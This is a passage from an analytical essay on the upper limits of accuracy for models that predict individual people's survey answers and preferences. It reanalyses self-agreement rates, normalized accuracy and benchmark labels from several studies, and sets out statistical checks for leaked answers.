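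On the remaining 150 questions, participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers after two weeks. The survey's questions have different numbers of options, and random guessing would be right 35% of the time. Choosing the sample's most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time.

This design avoids two weaknesses of the retests of AI preferences. Everyone answered the same questions, so the accuracy of the most common answer directly estimates the pooled ceiling. The self-agreement rate also comes from the same people and questions as the model's test labels. It is based on more than 150,000 repeated answers, compared with 75 in the memory study.

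For questions with several options, the ceiling lies between $S$ and $\sqrt{S}$, here 79.5% and about 89%. The largest possible per-user gain is this ceiling minus the pooled ceiling, or 20 to 30 points. The simulation with both the interview and the survey answers scored 72.8%, a gain of 13.5 points, about three times the 4.4 points that Ryan and colleagues gained from personas on Chatbot Arena.

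The difference is partly explained by the questions, many of which ask about stable facts and attitudes that vary greatly between people, such as work, family and religion. According to a language model's labels for 200 participants, the interview stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. A chatbot user's earlier choices seldom reveal their next one so directly.

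Participants may have remembered some of their answers, in which case even the lower bound of 79.5% could be too high. Park and colleagues note that their participants were more consistent over two weeks than earlier respondents had been in surveys two years apart, on 108 of the 131 questions they could compare. They take this as a sign that their benchmark isn't too lenient, but memory could produce the same pattern. The effect is probably modest, because few participants can have remembered most of their answers to well over a hundred questions after two weeks.

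### Dividing accuracy by self-agreement

The 2024 version of the study emphasised "normalized accuracy", which is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' self-agreement:

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{a}{S}.$$

The 2026 revision still reports this ratio in its supplement but leads with the raw figures. The combined simulation has a normalized accuracy of $72.8/79.5 = 0.92$, compared with 0.86 for the older GPT-4o simulations given the same information.

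A normalized accuracy of 1 means matching a participant's recorded answers as often as the participant does, which is 79.5% of the time. An imitator that gave each answer with exactly the same probability as the participant would score 1.

A perfect predictor does better, because it always gives the participant's most likely answer. It would score between 79.5% and 89%, for a normalized accuracy between 1 and about 1.12. The ceiling can be as high as $\sqrt{S}$, so normalized accuracy can be as high as $1/\sqrt{S}$, which is further above 1 when people are less consistent. A value above 1 is therefore legitimate, and a predictor with a value of 1 may still have room to improve.

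The ratio also makes weak models look good. Always predicting the most common answer uses no information about the individual, yet it gives a normalized accuracy of 0.75. A more informative measure is the share of the distance from the pooled ceiling to the per-user ceiling that a model has covered, which the table gives for both ends of the range. The normalized values are simple quotients and differ from some published values by up to 0.01.

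| Prediction | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Share of possible gain if the ceiling is 79.5% | Share if the ceiling is 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.44 | – | – |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% | 4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% | 34% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% | 45% |
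| Fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% | 53% |

The last row is for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model that the researchers trained on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions. The model may have achieved only about half of the possible gain, even though a normalized accuracy of 0.95 is close to 1.

Calculating the ratio for each person and then averaging can also inflate the result. On the Big Five personality test, the combined simulation's average correlation with participants' answers was 0.86, and the participants' own retest correlation was 0.95. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.91, but the published normalized value is 1.00. The most likely reason is that the researchers averaged individual ratios, so people with unstable answers raised the average. For example, if a model correlates at 0.8 with two people whose own retest correlations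 are 1.0 and 0.4, their ratios are 0.8 and 2.0. The average is 1.4, although the model's correlation with the first person is well below that person's retest correlation.

Participants' self-agreement on the survey also varied by political group, with a 5.2-point gap between the most and least consistent groups. The combined simulation's accuracy differed by the same amount between its best- and worst-predicted political groups, while the gap for simulations from demographics was 7.9 points. The combined simulation's gap could come from less stable answers in some groups rather than bias against them. Comparing each group's accuracy with its own self-agreement would help to distinguish these explanations.

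### Consistent people, unhelpful models

Park and colleagues' participants also played five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Noise in people's answers can't explain the models' weak results in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices in the two sessions differed by 0.21 on average. The combined simulation was off by 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone.

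The 0.21 serves the same purpose for error as self-agreement does for accuracy. A model that copied a participant's earlier choice would have an error of 0.21, so a perfect model would do at least as well. A perfect model's error must also be at least half of 0.21, because the gap between two choices is at most the sum of their distances from the person's typical choice. The lowest possible error is therefore between about 0.10 and 0.21. The five simulations had errors of 0.27 to 0.29, so each could improve by at least 0.06.

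Fine-tuned models had errors of 0.24 and 0.25, but they gave nearly everyone the same answer. The median is the single guess with the lowest average absolute error, so the models could beat the sample average without learning about individuals. Park and colleagues found that the simulations chose the money-maximising option too often, and giving them more information about the person didn't correct this.

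### Models that repeat themselves

Language models can be much more consistent than the people they simulate. On survey questions with ordered answers, participants' retest correlation was 0.76, and the combined simulation's correlation with their answers was 0.64. Dividing 0.64 by $\sqrt{0.76}$ corrects for the participants' inconsistency and gives 0.73. Park and colleagues also corrected for differences between two runs of the simulation, which raised the figure only to 0.74, so the two runs probably correlated at about 0.95 or higher.

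Such stability makes a model more accurate but a poor substitute for a population. Suppose 1,000 people would each answer yes to a question 80% of the time. The most accurate prediction for each person is yes, so a simulated survey would show 100% agreement, while a real one would show about 80%. Park and colleagues found that simulated answers varied less than real ones, with 87% of the participants' standard deviation in the combined simulation and 70% in the demographic simulation. Developers who want realistic variation have to accept lower accuracy, because a model that varies its answers as people do can't exceed their self-agreement.

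Some models are less consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open-weight language models judge the same material three times with the same instructions and settings. When asked to choose the better of two chatbot conversations or declare a tie, the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. If ties were rare, its self-agreement would be about 74%, similar to that of the crowdworkers in the retests of offensive language and hate speech.

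A model's own inconsistency lowers its score further below the ceiling. A model that would score 80% but randomly reverses one in ten of its predictions scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$. Taking the majority verdict of several runs can recover some of this loss without any new information about the user. When Haldar and Hockenmaier used the majority of three runs to judge whether summaries were factually consistent with their source, the three models' accuracies rose by 1.2 to 2.5 points. It therefore makes sense to run a model several times before attributing a shortfall to noisy labels.

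A judge can be consistent and still often disagree with the user. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 judged each pair of responses in both orders and picked the same response in 226 of 291 pairs (77.7%). Its choice matched the user's in only 60.2% of those 226 pairs.

### Recalculating the memory study's result

The memory study's own reward model scored 72.8%, and participants agreed with 73.9% of their earlier strong preferences. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of 0.985, which would suggest that the model has almost no room to improve.

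With two options, a self-agreement of 73.9% puts the ceiling between 73.9% and

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.739)-1}}{2} \approx 85\%.$$

The model could therefore be either 1 or 12 percentage points below its limit. Always choosing the response without memories scored 55.0%. The model's improvement over that baseline is 94% of the maximum possible in the first case and 60% in the second.

If every comparison has the same flip rate, that rate is about 15.4%, and the model's accuracy against users' primary labels is

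$$t = \frac{0.728 - 0.154}{1 - 2(0.154)} \approx 83\%.$$

The model would then mispredict the preferred response in about one comparison in six. If users are certain on some comparisons and guess on the others, the average flip rate is 26.1%, and the same formula gives an accuracy of 98% on the comparisons where users have a preference. The same published result could therefore come from a model that has little left to learn from the data or from one that still makes many avoidable mistakes.

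These calculations assume that the 73.9% is accurate. Ties and weaker second answers probably made it too low, which would leave the model more room to improve than calculated.

That room may be in the half of the comparisons where the model is less confident. The study reports accuracy on the most confident quarter, half and three-quarters of the comparisons, from which the accuracy of each quarter can be calculated. From most to least confident, the quarters come to about 89%, 79%, 61% and 63%. The model is therefore little better than the 55.0% baseline on the less confident half.

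Users may have had weak preferences on that half, or the model may have failed to capture what mattered to them. Retesting users on random samples from the confident and unconfident halves could help distinguish these explanations. If users reverse themselves much more often on the unconfident half, the model has correctly identified close choices. If they are equally consistent on both, the model is missing something it could learn. Sorting by the model's confidence also avoids the bias of sorting by the strength of the user's first answer, as long as the model hasn't been trained on those answers.

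The study supports only a rough upper limit on the possible per-user gain. Participants judged responses to their own queries, and nobody else judged the same pairs, so between-rater agreement wasn't measured. A version of the model without the memory-related features scored 67.0% using general characteristics such as length, headings and quality. If that version counts as a pooled model, the pooled ceiling is at least about 67%, and the gain is at most $85 - 67 = 18$ points. The memory-related features added 5.8 points.

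That version is not fully pooled, because the language model that scored some of the general features had access to the user's memories. One of the two responses was also written for that user, so its text may reveal some of the user's tastes. The sampling error on 291 comparisons is about five points. The 18 points is therefore only a rough estimate of how much a model could improve by using information about the user.

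### Labels without human choices

*Personalized RewardBench* appears to show a much larger gap. Its best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72.4% to 75.9% across three subject areas. The benchmark's "oracle", the same model given a written list of what the user wants, scored 97.8% to 99.1%. The paper concludes that reward models fail because they can't infer users' preferences, not because the dataset is noisy.

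The researchers took their questions from an existing dataset that lists, for each question, the points that matter to the person who asked it. A language model wrote one response that covered those points and another that avoided them, and the first was always labeled correct. The users never saw either response, so their indecision could not affect the labels.

Five human annotators split the 2,830 pairs and scored every response from 1 to 5 on factuality, relevance, helpfulness and how well it covered the user's points. On coverage, the intended winners averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 and the intended losers between 1.44 and 1.49. The annotators scored the intended winner higher in 2,827 pairs. When annotators were dissatisfied with a response, the researchers had it rewritten, and after two rounds a final checker approved every pair.

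This is strong evidence that the pairs follow their specification, but it does not show whether users would make the same choices in a retest. An annotator with the list would probably score the same response the same way next week. The user who wrote the question might still prefer a response that left out a listed point, for example because it was shorter, and might choose differently on another day.

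Another weakness of the oracle's score as an estimate of the ceiling is that the oracle judged its own responses. The paper's main text names Gemini 3 Flash as the writer of the responses, so the oracle had to recognise which of them followed a list that it could see. Its nearly perfect accuracy shows that the task is well defined, but doesn't measure how often people agree with themselves. It would therefore be wrong to treat 98% as the accuracy a per-user model could reach on real users' choices.

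Suppose users would pick the response that covers their points 80% of the time, independently of the models' errors. In the area where the best model scored 75.9% and the oracle 99.1%, the scores would fall to about 66% and 79% if measured against users' own choices. The gap would shrink from 23 points to 14. The models' ranking wouldn't change, so the benchmark could still be useful for choosing between them.

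Part of the gap between 50% and 76% may come from differences in response quality or style unrelated to the individual user, rather than from the reward models' general knowledge about people. The benchmark gives the models no information about the user by default, and the researchers attribute the models' success to overlap between personal wishes and ordinary good advice. But the losing responses also scored lower on general quality, averaging 4.30–4.55 for helpfulness compared with 4.89–4.97 for the winners. A simple classifier that counted only common function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the winner or loser correctly 61–65% of the time.

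### A score above the upper bound

Suppose raters' measured self-agreement rate is 74%, so the ceiling is at most 85%, but a model scores 92%. The easiest explanation to check is that the self-agreement rate is wrong. If it came from 46 comparisons, as in the memory study, the true rate could be 84% and the ceiling 91%, and the remaining one-point gap could be due to chance. A retest with several hundred comparisons would make an error this large much less likely.

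The limit also depends on where the labels came from. Labels derived from a written specification or a simulated user can contain almost no noise, so a limit based on human retests doesn't apply to them. Accuracy on a dataset that mixes human and synthetic labels can exceed that limit. If half the labels are noise-free and the other half have an 85% ceiling, a perfect model scores 92.5%.

Leaked answers are harder to rule out, but the retest itself can expose them. If a model has memorised the first answers for 30% of the test set and predicts perfectly on the rest, it will score about 90% on those first answers:

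$$0.3 \times 1.00 + 0.7 \times 0.85 \approx 0.90.$$

The memorised predictions match the second set of answers only as often as raters agree with themselves, so the score falls to about 82%. A model that hasn't memorised the answers would score about the same on both sets, as long as preferences and noise levels stayed the same between sessions.

Comparisons on which raters changed their minds give a more sensitive test for leaks, because the model must match either the first answer or the second. A model that hasn't seen the first answers should match about half of them, normally between 40 and 60 out of 100, while one that has memorised them will match far more. Park and colleagues report that scoring their simulations against the second set of answers didn't change the ranking of the simulations. A table of both scores for each simulation would also have allowed a direct check for leaks.

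In the same test, a model that exploits predictable noise may match the rater's first answer when given the first session's details and the second answer when given the second's. These details could include which response was on the left or what day it was. A model with leaked answers gives the first answer both times. The model that exploits noise has learned something real about how people choose, even if it has learned nothing about which response they would rather read.

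### A score close to self-agreement

With two options, the accuracy ceiling can be up to 12 points above a self-agreement rate of 68%, but only up to 5 points above a rate of 90%. Accuracy near the self-agreement rate is therefore weaker evidence that a model has reached the ceiling when raters are inconsistent, which is also when researchers are most tempted to blame the labels for the model's errors.

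A lack of improvement from newer models isn't good evidence of a limit. Park and colleagues' GPT-4o simulation scored 68.3% with the interview and survey answers, and the Claude Opus 5.5 simulation scored 72.8% with the same information. More reasoning effort didn't help the Claude model when it had only the interview. But a much smaller model trained on other participants' answers, with the same kinds of information about each person, scored 75.2%. The people and their answers were the same throughout, so the labels can't have been what held the earlier simulations back.

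A model that scores below self-agreement is also below the ceiling, provided the estimate of self-agreement is sound. The combined simulation's 72.8% is at least 6.7 points below the ceiling, whatever the pattern of noise. A model may not be able to learn to close that gap from the available information, since an interview may not mention what determines a particular answer.

A model score between self-agreement and the upper bound narrows the range of possible ceilings. If raters agree with themselves 74% of the time, the ceiling is between 74% and 85%. Suppose a model scores 82% on a large test set, and the checks find no leaked answers or synthetic labels. The ceiling must be at least about 82%, so later models can improve on this one by at most about three points.
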